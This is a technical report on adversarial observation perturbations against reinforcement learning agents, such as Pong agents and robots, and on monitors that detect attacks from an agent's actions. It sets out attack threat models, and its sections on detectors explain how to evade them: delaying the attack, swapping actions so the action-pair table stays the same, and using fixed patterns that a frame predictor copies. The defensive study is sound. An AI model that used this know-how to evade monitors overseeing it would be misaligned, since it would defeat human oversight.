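# Detecting adversarial perturbations in reinforcement learning agents from anomalous actions over an episode

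## The attack and what a monitor of actions can see

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, control robots and manage energy systems. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, and altering a network's input too slightly for a person to notice can change its output. An attacker who tampers with an agent's observations can therefore make it act badly while each input looks normal on its own. One defence is to monitor the agent's actions instead of its inputs, and raise an alarm when the pattern of actions over a run of the task differs from the pattern in runs without an attack.

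The Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis, is a common test case and a convenient example for defining terms. In the version that the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page documents, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. At each step the agent receives an observation, a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, and chooses one of six actions. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. An episode is one full game, and the return is the total reward over the episode. In Pong the return is the agent's points minus the computer's, and it ranges from −21 to 21 because the first side to reach 21 wins. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tried each of the six actions by hand and found only three distinct effects: the paddle stays, goes up or goes down.

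Experimenters usually simplify the image before the agent gets it. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) turned each frame into an 84 by 84 grey image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and gave the network the last four frames together. Their agents chose an action once every four frames. Because the game runs at 60 frames a second, they made fifteen decisions a second, each counted as one step.

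### Small changes to the observation

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the agent's observations that makes it choose worse actions. The usual measure of "small" is a bound ε on every pixel. If $r$ is the perturbation and $r_i$ the change to pixel $i$, then

$$\max_i |r_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

With pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 allows a shift of about two and a half grey levels out of 255.

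Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to attack trained agents in this way. They tested four Atari games and three training algorithms, and in many cases ε = 0.001, a quarter of one grey level, cut the agent's return by half or more. Converting the altered image to ordinary 8-bit encoding makes it indistinguishable from the original, so an attack this small needs access to the numbers that go into the network. Altering the scene in front of the camera would not be enough. The direction of the change matters more than its size. Kos and Song found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected a Pong agent, whereas adversarial perturbations succeeded at much lower levels.

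A universal perturbation is one fixed perturbation, computed beforehand, that misleads the agent in most states of the game. An attack is uniformly applied if it adds a perturbation at every step of the episode, a tactic that Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) named the uniform attack in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Huang and colleagues attacked at every step but computed a fresh perturbation for each image, so their perturbations were not universal. An attacker could also apply a universal perturbation only at chosen moments.

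One pattern can mislead an agent in different states. Kos and Song found an early sign of this when they recomputed the perturbation only at every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between. The attack worked as well as with a fresh perturbation for each frame, but it had little effect when they left those nine frames clean. So a perturbation made for one frame still misleads the agent on the next several. Tekgul and Marchal later used a single pattern for any state in any later episode.

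### What the attacker needs, and what the attack does

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy as parts of such a system that an attacker could target. The attacks considered here alter only the observations, after training has finished.

In Tekgul and Marchal's threat model, the attacker also knows the agent's full network (a "white-box" attack) and can read the agent's memory but not write to it. The attacker cannot reset the game or return to an earlier moment, and must keep ε small to escape notice. The aim is a low return. Luring the agent to a particular state would be a targeted attack.

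Universal perturbations are attractive to an attacker because time is short. A frame lasts about 16.7 milliseconds, and the agent's own computing leaves the attacker some 16 milliseconds. An earlier method that computed its perturbation during the game took 5.3 seconds, so the attacker would have had to freeze the game. Computing a fresh perturbation for each observation took only 1.3 milliseconds, but by then the agent has already stored three of the four frames it is about to use, and the attacker would have to rewrite them. A universal perturbation avoids both problems. Tekgul and Marchal computed theirs offline, which took from about five seconds to a little over two minutes for the Pong agent, depending on the variant. During play they only had to add it to the incoming frame, which took 0.027 milliseconds.

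At ε = 0.01, the attacks reduced the average return of an undefended Pong agent, which had won every game 21 to 0, to between −19.8 and −21 over ten games. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the average fell from 34 to between 0.5 and 4. Random noise within the same bound caused no significant drop. The attacks were less effective on some other agents. One Freeway agent, trained with a different algorithm, kept part of its return, and the attacks worked well on two simulated walking robots only once the bound reached about 0.2.

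The evidence is mixed on how far those numbers carry over to newer agents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, ran the same kind of fixed perturbation against DreamerV3, an agent that folds each observation into a running internal memory rather than reacting only to the latest frames. In Pong, its return fell only from 21 to 18, although the bound was 24/255, more than nine times as large. The exact figure deserves little weight, because it comes from five episodes and Wang and colleagues were promoting their own competing attack. A plausible explanation for the small drop is that a memory that blends many frames dilutes the effect of each one. But the same type of agent was more vulnerable in other tests. The fixed perturbation cut its reward by 23% on a simulated walking task, and Wang and colleagues' own attack, which readjusts the perturbation at every frame, reduced its return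 in Pong to 3.

Robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations have fared worse. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five kinds of these policies on three robot-arm tasks, each time with one perturbation made offline. Average task success fell by at least 65% when the attacker knew the network. Perturbations made for one kind of policy also worked on others whose parameters the attacker had never seen, in the worst case cutting success on a task by 100%. This considerably loosens the assumption that the attacker knows the target network. In other recent work, the change need not be hard to see. The attacker in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) pastes a single patch into every camera frame of a robot that follows written instructions, shifting and rotating the patch each time. A bound on how much each pixel changes does not describe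 this attack, but the same pattern is still present at every step.

### Why watch the actions

The perturbation is hard to detect in the images because the attacker chose it to be hard to find, and the four grey frames contain about 28,000 pixel values in which to hide it. Researchers have built detectors that look for perturbations in the inputs of image classifiers, but Tekgul and Marchal point out that these have failed against attackers who adapt the perturbation to the detector.

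Actions carry much less information than observations, but an attack on the observations can affect the episode only through them. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) explains that altering an observation doesn't change the true state of the environment, so it affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's decision. If an attacker perturbs every frame of a Pong game but the agent still makes the same moves, the ball and paddles follow the same paths and the score is the same. An attack that lowers the return must therefore have changed at least one action. Attack designers explicitly target the actions. For example, the search for a misleading object in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), another attack on robots, rewards candidates for pushing the robot's sequence of actions away from its normal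 course.

*PGN* (2023) makes the same point using Pong. Someone watching a game can hardly tell whether the agent's observations are genuine, but can see that the paddle keeps moving away from the ball.

The argument has two limits that matter for a monitor. It guarantees at least one changed action, but not many, and it does not show that a changed action does harm. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) claims that any change in the selected action lowers the agent's total reward, but this assumes that the original action was strictly better than all the others, and often it is not. In a Pong game described by Lin and colleagues, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball is close to the paddle, switches the agent's move from up to down and loses the point, while a perturbation at step 25, when the ball is far away, does no harm. A larger disturbance also does not always do more damage over a whole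 episode. Wang and colleagues measured how far each attack shifted the agent's action probabilities on the walking task. The attack with the largest shift reduced the reward by only 17%, while another with a smaller shift reduced it by 26%.

Researchers therefore keep a separate count of how much an attack disturbs behaviour. The action change rate is the share of steps at which the perturbation makes the agent take a different action. If $s_t$ is the clean observation at step $t$, $r_t$ the perturbation, $\pi(s)$ the action that the policy selects for $s$, and $T$ the number of steps in the episode, then

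$$\text{action change rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi(s_t+r_t)\neq\pi(s_t)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they do not. *PGN* uses the complement, the "action consistency ratio", as a measure of stealth: the ideal attack for this purpose ruins the return while leaving most actions as they were. The count includes harmless swaps. Two of Pong's six actions may move the paddle in exactly the same way, and trading one for the other still registers as a change.

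Action change rates vary more than one would expect from the returns. Tekgul and Marchal designed their main attacks to find a pattern that changes the agent's choice in 95% of the important states in a recorded episode. During play, the rate was only 20% to 30% in some Freeway episodes, and their detector, AD³, did less well there.

### The monitor's task and how to score it

The monitor cannot compute the action change rate because that requires the clean observation, and under attack the agent receives only the altered one. In the simplest version of the task, the monitor has the actions so far, $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_t$, and at each step it must either raise an alarm or wait for another action. It has no information about whether an attack is under way, when one might begin, what the pattern is or how large ε is. For comparison, it has only clean episodes recorded beforehand in a safe setting.

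After a few changed actions, the game is in an unusual state, with the paddle at the wrong end or the score lopsided. The agent may then produce strange action sequences even at steps where the perturbation changes nothing, which would help a monitor of actions detect the attack. An unlucky clean game can also lead to strange sequences, which is one source of error.

To test a monitor, researchers run it on a mixture of clean and attacked episodes. Precision is the share of alarms that the monitor raises during an attack, and the rest are false alarms. Recall is the share of attacked episodes in which the monitor raises the alarm.

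Precision depends heavily on the mix of attacked and clean episodes. A monitor that catches every attack and raises an alarm in 5% of clean episodes has a precision of about 95% on 100 attacked and 100 clean episodes. If an attacker targets one episode in a thousand, the same monitor produces about fifty false alarms for each true one, and its precision is about 2%. The false alarm rate per episode, the share of clean episodes in which an alarm occurs, is the safer number to compare because it stays at 5% in both cases.

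Most monitors compute a score and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold increases both recall and false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under that curve, or AUC, is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

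None of these measures takes account of time. An alarm on the last step before the agent loses would count the same towards recall as one in the first minute. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the attack and the alarm. At fifteen decisions a second, a delay of 300 steps is twenty seconds of Pong. Tekgul and Marchal suggest suspending the game once the alarm sounds, which prevents a loss if the computer has not yet reached 21 points. An average delay covers only the attacks that the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses all the difficult ones can look fast.

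## Comparing an episode's action pattern with the normal pattern

Tekgul and Marchal, with Shelly Wang and N. Asokan, proposed the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³) alongside their attacks. It relies on what they call temporal coherence, meaning that the probabilities of the agent's next action, given its last one, are much the same in every clean episode. A Pong agent might, for example, repeat its last move nine times out of ten in clean games and much less often under attack. Tekgul and Marchal observed that attacks disrupt this pattern, and AD³ measures how far the current episode departs from it.

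### From action pairs to a score

Before deployment, the defender runs the agent for $k_1$ clean episodes in a safe environment. Tekgul and Marchal used twelve. The detector counts how often each action $b$ comes directly after each action $a$. If $C(a,b)$ is that count, then dividing by the total for $a$ gives the conditional action distribution, which is the probability of each next action given the last one:

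$$q(b\mid a)=\frac{C(a,b)}{\sum_{b'}C(a,b')} .$$

Linguists call this a bigram model when they use it to predict a word from the previous one. For Pong's six actions, it is a table with a row for each previous action and a column for each next action.

During deployment, the detector keeps the clean table $q$ fixed and fills in a second table for the current episode. This second table starts empty, and each step adds one to a single cell. Dividing each row by its total gives $p_t(b\mid a)$, the episode's conditional action distribution up to step $t$.

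The detector then needs a number for how far $p_t$ lies from $q$. Tekgul and Marchal chose the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a list kept by an intergovernmental organisation, recommends it for a similar purpose: checking whether the data that a system meets in use have drifted from its training data, including under adversarial conditions. For a single row, the divergence is

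$$D_a=\sum_b p_t(b\mid a)\,\ln\frac{p_t(b\mid a)}{q(b\mid a)} .$$

It is zero if the two rows agree and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. A natural way to combine the rows is to weight each one by how often the agent has used it in this episode:

$$D_t=\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,D_a ,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of pairs so far that begin with action $a$ and $N$ is the number of all pairs so far. $D_t$ is the anomaly score. AD³ computes one at every step after an initial waiting period, and raises the alarm when enough recent scores exceed a threshold.

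A small invented case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose an agent has only two actions, up and down. In clean episodes it switches from one to the other on 10% of steps, and under attack on 40%, each step independently of the others. Typical counts would look like this:

| Last action, next action | Count in 12,000 clean pairs | Clean probability | Count in 200 attacked pairs | Probability under attack |
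|---|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | 5,400 | 0.9 | 60 | 0.6 |
| up, down | 600 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.4 |
| down, up | 600 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.4 |
| down, down | 5,400 | 0.9 | 60 | 0.6 |

Both rows have the same divergence:

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}=0.5545-0.2433\approx 0.311 \text{ nats per step.}$$

On average, each attacked step makes the observed actions about 1.36 times as probable under the attacked pattern as under the clean one ($e^{0.311}\approx1.36$). Over ten steps, that factor grows to about 22.

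The example also shows why the detector counts pairs of consecutive actions. The agent moves up on half of all steps with or without an attack, so a count of single actions would be the same in both cases. The attack changes only how long the agent repeats a move, from an average of ten steps to two and a half.

### Choices that change the score

Tekgul and Marchal describe the comparison in words and give no formula, so $D_t$ is one reading of their method. Anyone who rebuilds the detector from the paper has to settle some details that can change the score considerably. Readers can check the code released with the paper to see which versions produced the published results.

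KL divergence is not symmetric, so the score depends on its direction. Measuring how far the clean table lies from the attacked one gives 0.226 nats in the example instead of 0.311. This difference hardly matters by itself, since the defender can adjust the threshold. The direction matters far more when a table contains zeros. With the formula above, the score becomes infinite as soon as the agent makes a pair of actions that never occurred in the clean episodes. In the reverse direction, the score is infinite from the first step until the current episode has included every pair that the clean episodes contain.

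The usual remedy for zeros is to add a small number α to every count before dividing. The choice of α determines how strongly the detector reacts to action pairs absent from the clean table. Suppose an agent has six actions, and the clean table has 3,000 pairs that begin with "up", none of which continue with "fire". In the current episode, "fire" has followed "up" five times out of a hundred. This one cell adds 0.25 nats to its row's divergence with α = 1, and 0.48 nats with α = 0.01. Skipping such cells would also keep the score finite, but it would discard what may be the clearest evidence of an attack.

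Weighting matters most for actions that the agent rarely takes. Suppose an agent has used one of its six actions only once in 400 steps, and the action that came next normally follows it 20% of the time. The episode's row puts all its probability on that one successor, so its divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, although nothing unusual has happened. If rows are weighted by how often the agent takes each action, this row adds 0.004 to the score. If all six rows counted equally, it would add 0.27, almost as much as the whole attack in the two-action example.

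Weighting by use measures changes within rows but ignores changes in how often the agent uses each row. A defender who cares about those changes can instead compare the probabilities of whole pairs. The resulting divergence equals $D_t$ plus the divergence between the overall frequencies of the first actions.

### What pair counts leave out

The score depends only on each action and the one immediately before it. It does not depend on the observations, the agent's confidence in its choices, or when in the episode each pair of actions occurred.

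Without the observations, the detector cannot determine whether an action suited the situation. Suppose an attack swaps the two actions in the example on every step, so that the agent goes up whenever it should go down. The action change rate is 100%, but the agent still switches on 10% of steps, so the table is the same as before and the divergence is zero. In a real game, the unusual states that follow might still make the attack detectable, but the detector would then be responding to a consequence of the attack rather than to the wrong moves themselves.

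Leaving out older actions can also hide a change completely. If a clean agent repeats the cycle up, up, down, down, each action is followed by itself half the time and by the other action half the time. An attack that made the agent choose by coin flip would produce the same table of action pairs. A table of triples would reveal the attack, because "up, up" is always followed by "down" in clean play but only half the time under attack.

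Tekgul and Marchal tested sequences of other lengths and found that pairs worked best, though they give no figures for the comparison. One likely reason is that longer sequences need more data. With six actions, a table of pairs has 36 cells and a table of triples has 216, but an episode provides about the same number of steps to fill either table.

A large number of possible actions causes the same difficulty. Tekgul and Marchal evaluated AD³ only on games with few possible actions, although they also attacked simulated robots with continuous actions. To count pairs for a robot leg with three joints, a defender could divide each joint's range into five bins, which gives 125 possible actions and 15,625 possible pairs. A detector for such a robot would probably need a different way of describing its movements.

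In Pong, by contrast, the six actions have only three distinct effects, so a defender could merge the equivalent ones and use a table of nine cells. The table would fill faster, but the detector would miss an attack that made the agent swap one action for its equivalent. Such swaps are harmless in themselves, but they are useful evidence that someone is tampering with the observations.

### Why the score starts high

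At the start of an episode the table is nearly empty, so it differs from the clean one even if the agent behaves normally. After a single pair, the row in use gives one next action a probability of 1. Tekgul and Marchal describe the distribution as unstable at first and the divergence as "naturally high".

The size of this effect follows from the usual sampling error. Suppose the agent is behaving normally and a row has $n_a$ pairs. The observed share of next action $b$ then varies around its true probability $q_b$ with variance $q_b(1-q_b)/n_a$. For small deviations, the KL divergence is close to

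$$\frac12\sum_b\frac{(p_b-q_b)^2}{q_b} .$$

Putting in the variance gives an expected divergence of $\frac12\sum_b(1-q_b)/n_a$. For $A$ possible actions the probabilities sum to 1, so this equals $(A-1)/(2n_a)$. Weighting the row by $n_a/N$ cancels $n_a$, and adding up all $A$ rows gives

$$\mathbb{E}[D_t]\approx\frac{A(A-1)}{2N} .$$

Noise alone produces a positive score, which shrinks as the episode goes on and does not depend on the agent's habits. For the agent with two actions, the expected score from noise is $1/N$, which falls to 0.017 after 60 steps. ($N$ counts pairs, so it is one less than the number of actions taken, but the difference soon becomes negligible.) With six actions, the expected score is 0.25 after 60 steps and 0.04 after 400. The 0.25 is close to the 0.311 that the attack causes in the two-action example.

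An attacked episode has sampling noise too, so its score would usually still be higher than a clean episode's at the same step. But AD³ uses one threshold for the whole episode, and a threshold low enough to detect an attack at step 2,000 would be below almost every clean score at step 60. Tekgul and Marchal therefore use a warm-up of $t_1$ steps, during which the detector fills its table but cannot raise an alarm.

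Tekgul and Marchal tried combinations of settings and chose warm-ups of 60 to 400 steps, depending on the game. At fifteen decisions a second, 400 steps is about 27 seconds of play during which the detector cannot flag an attack. That would be too long in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, because an attacked game can be over after 112 steps. They used a warm-up of 60 steps for that game. The standard version of Breakout has four actions, which makes the expected noise after 60 steps about 0.1, more than twice that of a six-action agent after 400 steps. They attribute the detector's false alarms in Breakout to this slow convergence.

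The noise formula is an approximation that is most accurate for rows with plenty of data. After 60 steps, a table of 36 cells has fewer than two entries per cell on average, so the 0.25 is only a rough guide. Many agents also almost never take certain pairs of actions. The cells for these pairs usually add less noise than the formula predicts, but the score jumps when one of the pairs occurs.

Correcting the score for noise could let a defender skip the warm-up, but it would turn small, harmless differences between long episodes into false alarms. Multiplying the score by $2N$ makes its expected value in clean play about $A(A-1)$ at every step, so a single threshold could be used from early on. This works if all clean episodes follow the same table exactly, but real ones differ a little. For example, if the two-action agent switches on 15% of steps in one clean game, the uncorrected score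 settles at about 0.012 and stays there however long the game lasts. After 2,000 steps, the corrected score is near 50, while the formula predicts 2.

In explaining the success of an attack, Tekgul and Marchal note that Atari games are controlled environments in which episodes of the same agent do not differ much from one another. This similarity also makes a clean table learned from twelve episodes more trustworthy. In a less predictable environment, twelve episodes might miss much of the agent's normal variation, and running the current episode for longer would not make up for that.

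### Attacks that start late

The running table contains every pair since the start of the episode. Tekgul and Marchal designed AD³ for attacks at every step, and the full history helps detect these because the noise keeps shrinking while the attack's effect stays the same. If an attack begins halfway through, the earlier clean steps dilute its effect on the table.

Suppose the two-action agent plays 1,000 clean steps and then 100 under attack. It has switched about 100 times in the first part and 40 times in the second, or on 12.7% of all steps. The score is

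$$0.127\ln\frac{0.127}{0.1}+0.873\ln\frac{0.873}{0.9}\approx0.004 ,$$

about an eightieth of the 0.311 that the attacked steps would give on their own. The clean game in which the agent switched on 15% of steps had a score three times as high. With six actions, the expected noise alone would be 0.014 at this point.

The score falls so far because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference. If attacked steps make up a share $f$ of the episode, the score in this example is about $0.5f^2$ while $f$ is small, so halving the share cuts the score to a quarter. An attacker who waits can therefore interfere with many steps while the earlier clean steps keep the score low. After a longer wait, the detector needs more steps before the score rises again.

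### Sliding windows

The simplest remedy is to use a sliding window of length $W$, so that the table holds only the last $W$ pairs and the detector removes the oldest pair as it adds a new one. This is a change to AD³. The original uses a window to count how many recent scores exceeded the threshold, but it computes each score from the whole episode so far.

The following table gives the score in the two-action example after 1,000 clean steps, leaving out sampling noise.

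| Attacked steps so far | Score from the whole episode | Score from the last 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.311 |
| 300 | 0.023 | 0.311 |
| 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.311 |

After 50 attacked steps (about three seconds of Pong), the window's score is as high as the full table's score after 1,000 (more than a minute).

However, using a window leaves noise in the score throughout the episode. In the formula for the expected clean score, $W$ replaces $N$, so the score stays at about $A(A-1)/(2W)$ for the rest of the episode. With a window of 100, that is 0.01 for two actions, which is small next to 0.311, and about 0.15 for six actions. Lengthening the window to 400 lowers the six-action score to 0.04, but an attack then needs 400 steps, or 27 seconds, to fill the window.

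Because the noise in a fixed window doesn't shrink as the episode gets longer, it also hides weak attacks that the full table would eventually reveal. If an attack from the first step raises the agent's switching rate from 10% to only 12%, the score is 0.002. After 5,000 steps, the expected noise in the full table is 0.0002, so the attack stands out if clean episodes really are that consistent. In a window of 100 pairs, the expected noise is five times as large as the attack's effect.

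The best window length depends on the attack's strength and duration, which the defender does not know beforehand. Gradually discounting old pairs avoids a sharp cut-off, but the defender still has to choose the discount rate. The defender can also score both a short window and the full table. The short window would catch strong attacks soon after they start, and the full table would catch weak ones that last. However, a second score adds another chance of a false alarm, so both thresholds would have to be higher than if the defender used either score alone.

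## Scoring each action against what the situation calls for

An agent that goes up whenever it should go down can leave the table of action pairs unchanged. To detect this, a monitor needs the ball's position and the move the agent would normally make there. It needs a view of the situation separate from the agent's own observation, which the attacker has altered. The wrong move may be what the policy normally chooses given the altered frame, so a monitor that relies on the same frame could fail to flag it.

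A monitor with clean observations and a copy of the policy could compute the right action probabilities and check the agent's actions against them, without having to learn anything. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers this case for games with several players. Its tests use likelihood ratios, which divide the probability of the observed actions under one policy by their probability under another. Clean observations are usually harder to get than a copy of the policy, and researchers have tried to get them from earlier frames and from other agents.

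### Visual foresight

The method based on earlier frames comes from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*. (The first author also led the work on attack timing mentioned earlier.) A second neural network, the frame predictor, takes the last few frames and the actions that went with them, and outputs the frame that should come next. The detector then runs the agent's policy twice, once on the observed frame $x_t$ and once on the predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$. If $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ for frame $x$, the anomaly score is the sum of the differences:

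$$\delta_t=\sum_a \big|\pi(a\mid \hat{x}_t)-\pi(a\mid x_t)\big| .$$

Suppose the policy gives "up" 80%, "stay" 15% and "down" 5% on the predicted frame, but 10%, 20% and 70% on the observed one. The score is 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.65 = 1.40, out of a maximum of 2. The detector flags the frame if the score passes a threshold. The agent can then keep playing by acting on the predicted frame instead.

Lin and colleagues tested the detector on five Atari games, with an attacker who perturbed a random half of the steps by at most 0.003 per pixel, less than one grey level. They counted a perturbation as a detection target only if it changed the agent's action. The detector compared favourably with three others designed for single images. In another test, they attacked for 200 frames at a time, and the detector's score closely followed the attacked stretches.

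A simpler detector would compare the predicted and observed frames directly, without running the policy on them. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) did this for physical disturbances, using a monitor that predicts the next 16 steps and later measures how far the real observations differed. The error rose when gravity was increased by 50% in a simulated walking task, and when a real drone was hit with a broomstick. A few of the other changes tested were indistinguishable from noise in the average error. Adversarial perturbations are likely to be harder to detect this way, because the attacker limits the change to every pixel. With a bound of 0.003, the average difference between the frames can rise by at most 0.003, and the predictor's ordinary errors would have to be smaller than that for the attack to stand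 out. Running the policy on both frames magnifies the difference, because the attacker chose the perturbation for its effect on the policy.

Comparing actions can also magnify the predictor's mistakes. A predicted Pong frame with the ball slightly out of place is almost perfect as an image, but the agent might respond to it with a different move. Lin and colleagues tested versions of their Pong predictor from several stages of training and found that detection improved as its predictions became more accurate. They expect the method to work in games and controlled settings such as indoor robotics, but doubt that it extends easily to settings where appearances vary and the near future is uncertain.

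The method needs the predicted frame to be accurate in clean play and to stay clean during an attack, when the frames that go into the predictor may themselves be perturbed. Lin and colleagues argue that it does stay clean, because the attacker designed the perturbation to fool the policy and the predictor is a different network. This is plausible for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, which is the only kind they tested. But it is an empirical assumption, and it could fail in at least three ways.

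A universal perturbation, which adds the same pattern to every frame, might escape detection. Much of a Pong frame is the same as the frame before, so a good predictor learns to copy most of the previous frame. If the earlier frames contain a faint pattern, the predictor might copy that too. The policy would then make the same mistake on the predicted and actual frames, and the score would be low. A perturbation that changes with each frame is less likely to be copied into the prediction.

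The agent's stack of four frames is another weak point. When Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt the method, they used three observed frames to predict the fourth, so only part of the agent's input was a prediction. If the attacker perturbs every frame, the three observed frames are perturbed in both inputs the detector compares. Tekgul and Marchal found that the method protected the agent less well against universal perturbations than against fresh ones, which is consistent with both explanations but doesn't distinguish between them.

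Finally, perturbations can mislead predictive models themselves. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents of the Dreamer family, which plan with a learned model of how their surroundings change, on 20 simulated control tasks. Attacks on the model's internal state, or on the agreement between its predictions and what it observes, could do as much damage as attacks on the choice of action. Errors can also stay in these agents' memory after the perturbation has ended. Lin and colleagues' predictor is less exposed to that problem because it uses only a few recent frames. The attacker in *ARB4WM* also had full access to the predictive model and deliberately targeted it. The results therefore show that a learned predictor is no safer than a policy when an attacker targets it, but not that an attack on the policy alone would corrupt a separate predictor.

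### Teammates that watch one another

A monitor with its own sensors avoids these problems, at least as long as the attacker cannot reach those sensors. In 2023, Kazari, Shereen and Dán proposed in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the members of a team monitor one another. Each agent has its own partial view of the task, and all of them share one reward. The attacker controls one member, the victim, by altering its observations or by choosing its actions directly. The other agents cannot tell which method the attacker is using, because all they see of the victim is its actions.

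Each agent has a separate predictor for every teammate. The predictor is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory that it updates at every step. It takes the observing agent's observations and actions so far and outputs a probability for each action the teammate could take next. Kazari and colleagues trained the predictors on 20,000 clean episodes after the agents had finished learning. Standard statistical tests compare a sequence of actions with one fixed distribution, as pair counting does with its clean table. Here the expected distribution changes at every step, so Kazari and colleagues needed a score that is comparable across steps.

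If $p_t(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$ at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action that the teammate took, the normality score is

$$z_t=\ln\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)} .$$

An action's score is the natural log of the probability the observer gave that action divided by the probability it gave the most likely action. The score is zero if the teammate took the most likely action and negative otherwise. For example, if the observer's most likely action is shooting, with probability 0.70, and the teammate instead retreats, which had probability 0.02, the score is ln(0.02/0.70), or about −3.6.

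Dividing by the largest probability accounts for the observer's uncertainty. An action with a predicted probability of 0.15 is surprising if the most likely alternative had 0.80, and it scores −1.67. The same action scores only −0.29 if the most likely alternative had 0.20, because the observer had no clear expectation. The plain logarithm of 0.15 is −1.90 in both cases, so a monitor that used it would penalise the teammate whenever the observer was unsure.

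The correction is incomplete, however, because the average score in clean play still depends on how the predicted probabilities are spread across the actions. With six equally likely actions, the average is zero. With one action at probability 0.5 and five at 0.1, it is 0.5 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about −0.8. A monitor that averages the score over many steps, as Kazari and colleagues' does, has to tolerate this variation.

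A worse consequence of flat predictions is that every action scores close to zero, including the attacker's. Kazari and colleagues observed this in Tag, a game in which a team of three hunts a single prey. In the first few steps, the predictor assigns almost equal probabilities to the five possible actions, so the scores are near zero whether or not there is an attack. But in their StarCraft II battles, each unit has more than ten possible actions, and the predictor gives some of them a very low probability. An attacker who doesn't know about the monitor is likely to choose one of those eventually.

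They tested two attacks designed without regard to the detector. In the action attack, a program trained to minimise the team's reward chooses the victim's actions. In the observation attack, the attacker perturbs what the victim sees to steer it towards the actions such a program would choose. The table gives the AUC when the monitor averages the score over the episode so far.

| Task | Action attack | Observation attack |
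|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, five units against five | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft II, ten units against ten | 1 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.979 | 0.873 |

The lowest value, 0.873, comes from Level-Based Foraging, in which five agents collect food on a small grid. Kazari and colleagues mention two general limits that may be relevant here. Agents cannot predict each other well when their observations are largely unrelated, and a small change in one agent's behaviour may be enough to ruin a task that requires very precise cooperation.

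The observation attack is closer to the subject of this report than the action attack, but it isn't a universal perturbation, because the attacker computes each change separately to produce a particular harmful action. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern, so it doesn't give the attacker this control over which wrong action the agent takes. It is hard to say in advance whether that would make the agent's actions look more or less unusual.

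### Continuous actions

Many robots choose actions from a continuous range, such as how much force to apply at each joint, so there is no list of actions for a predictor to assign probabilities to. Dividing each dimension into intervals, as in the robot leg example, soon makes the list too long, because nine dimensions with only three intervals each give 19,683 possible actions.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead predict a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which is the bell curve extended to several dimensions. For an action with $d$ dimensions, the network outputs a mean $\mu$, which is the action the observer expects, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. The network outputs 54 numbers in total for a nine-dimensional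 action.

The normality score keeps its form, with the height of the bell curve in place of the probability. The curve is highest at $\mu$, so for an action $a$ the division leaves

$$z=-\tfrac12\,(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu) .$$

The expression after the factor $-\tfrac12$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action is from its expected value in units of the normal variation. In one dimension, an action two standard deviations from the mean has a squared distance of 4 and a score of −2.

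Unlike the discrete score, this one has the same average in every situation if the predictions are right. The proof is short. Rescale the deviation to $x=\Sigma^{-1/2}(a-\mu)$. The components $x_1,\dots,x_d$ are then independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and

$$z=-\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_k^2 .$$

Each $x_k^2$ has a mean of 1 and, because $x_k$ is Gaussian, a variance of 2. Therefore $z$ has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $\tfrac14\times 2d=d/2$.

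For a walking robot with four action dimensions, clean scores should average −2 with a standard deviation of about 1.4. An action that is two standard deviations off in every rescaled direction scores −8, more than four standard deviations below the average. A constant average also allows the use of CUSUM, a standard test for a shift in the mean.

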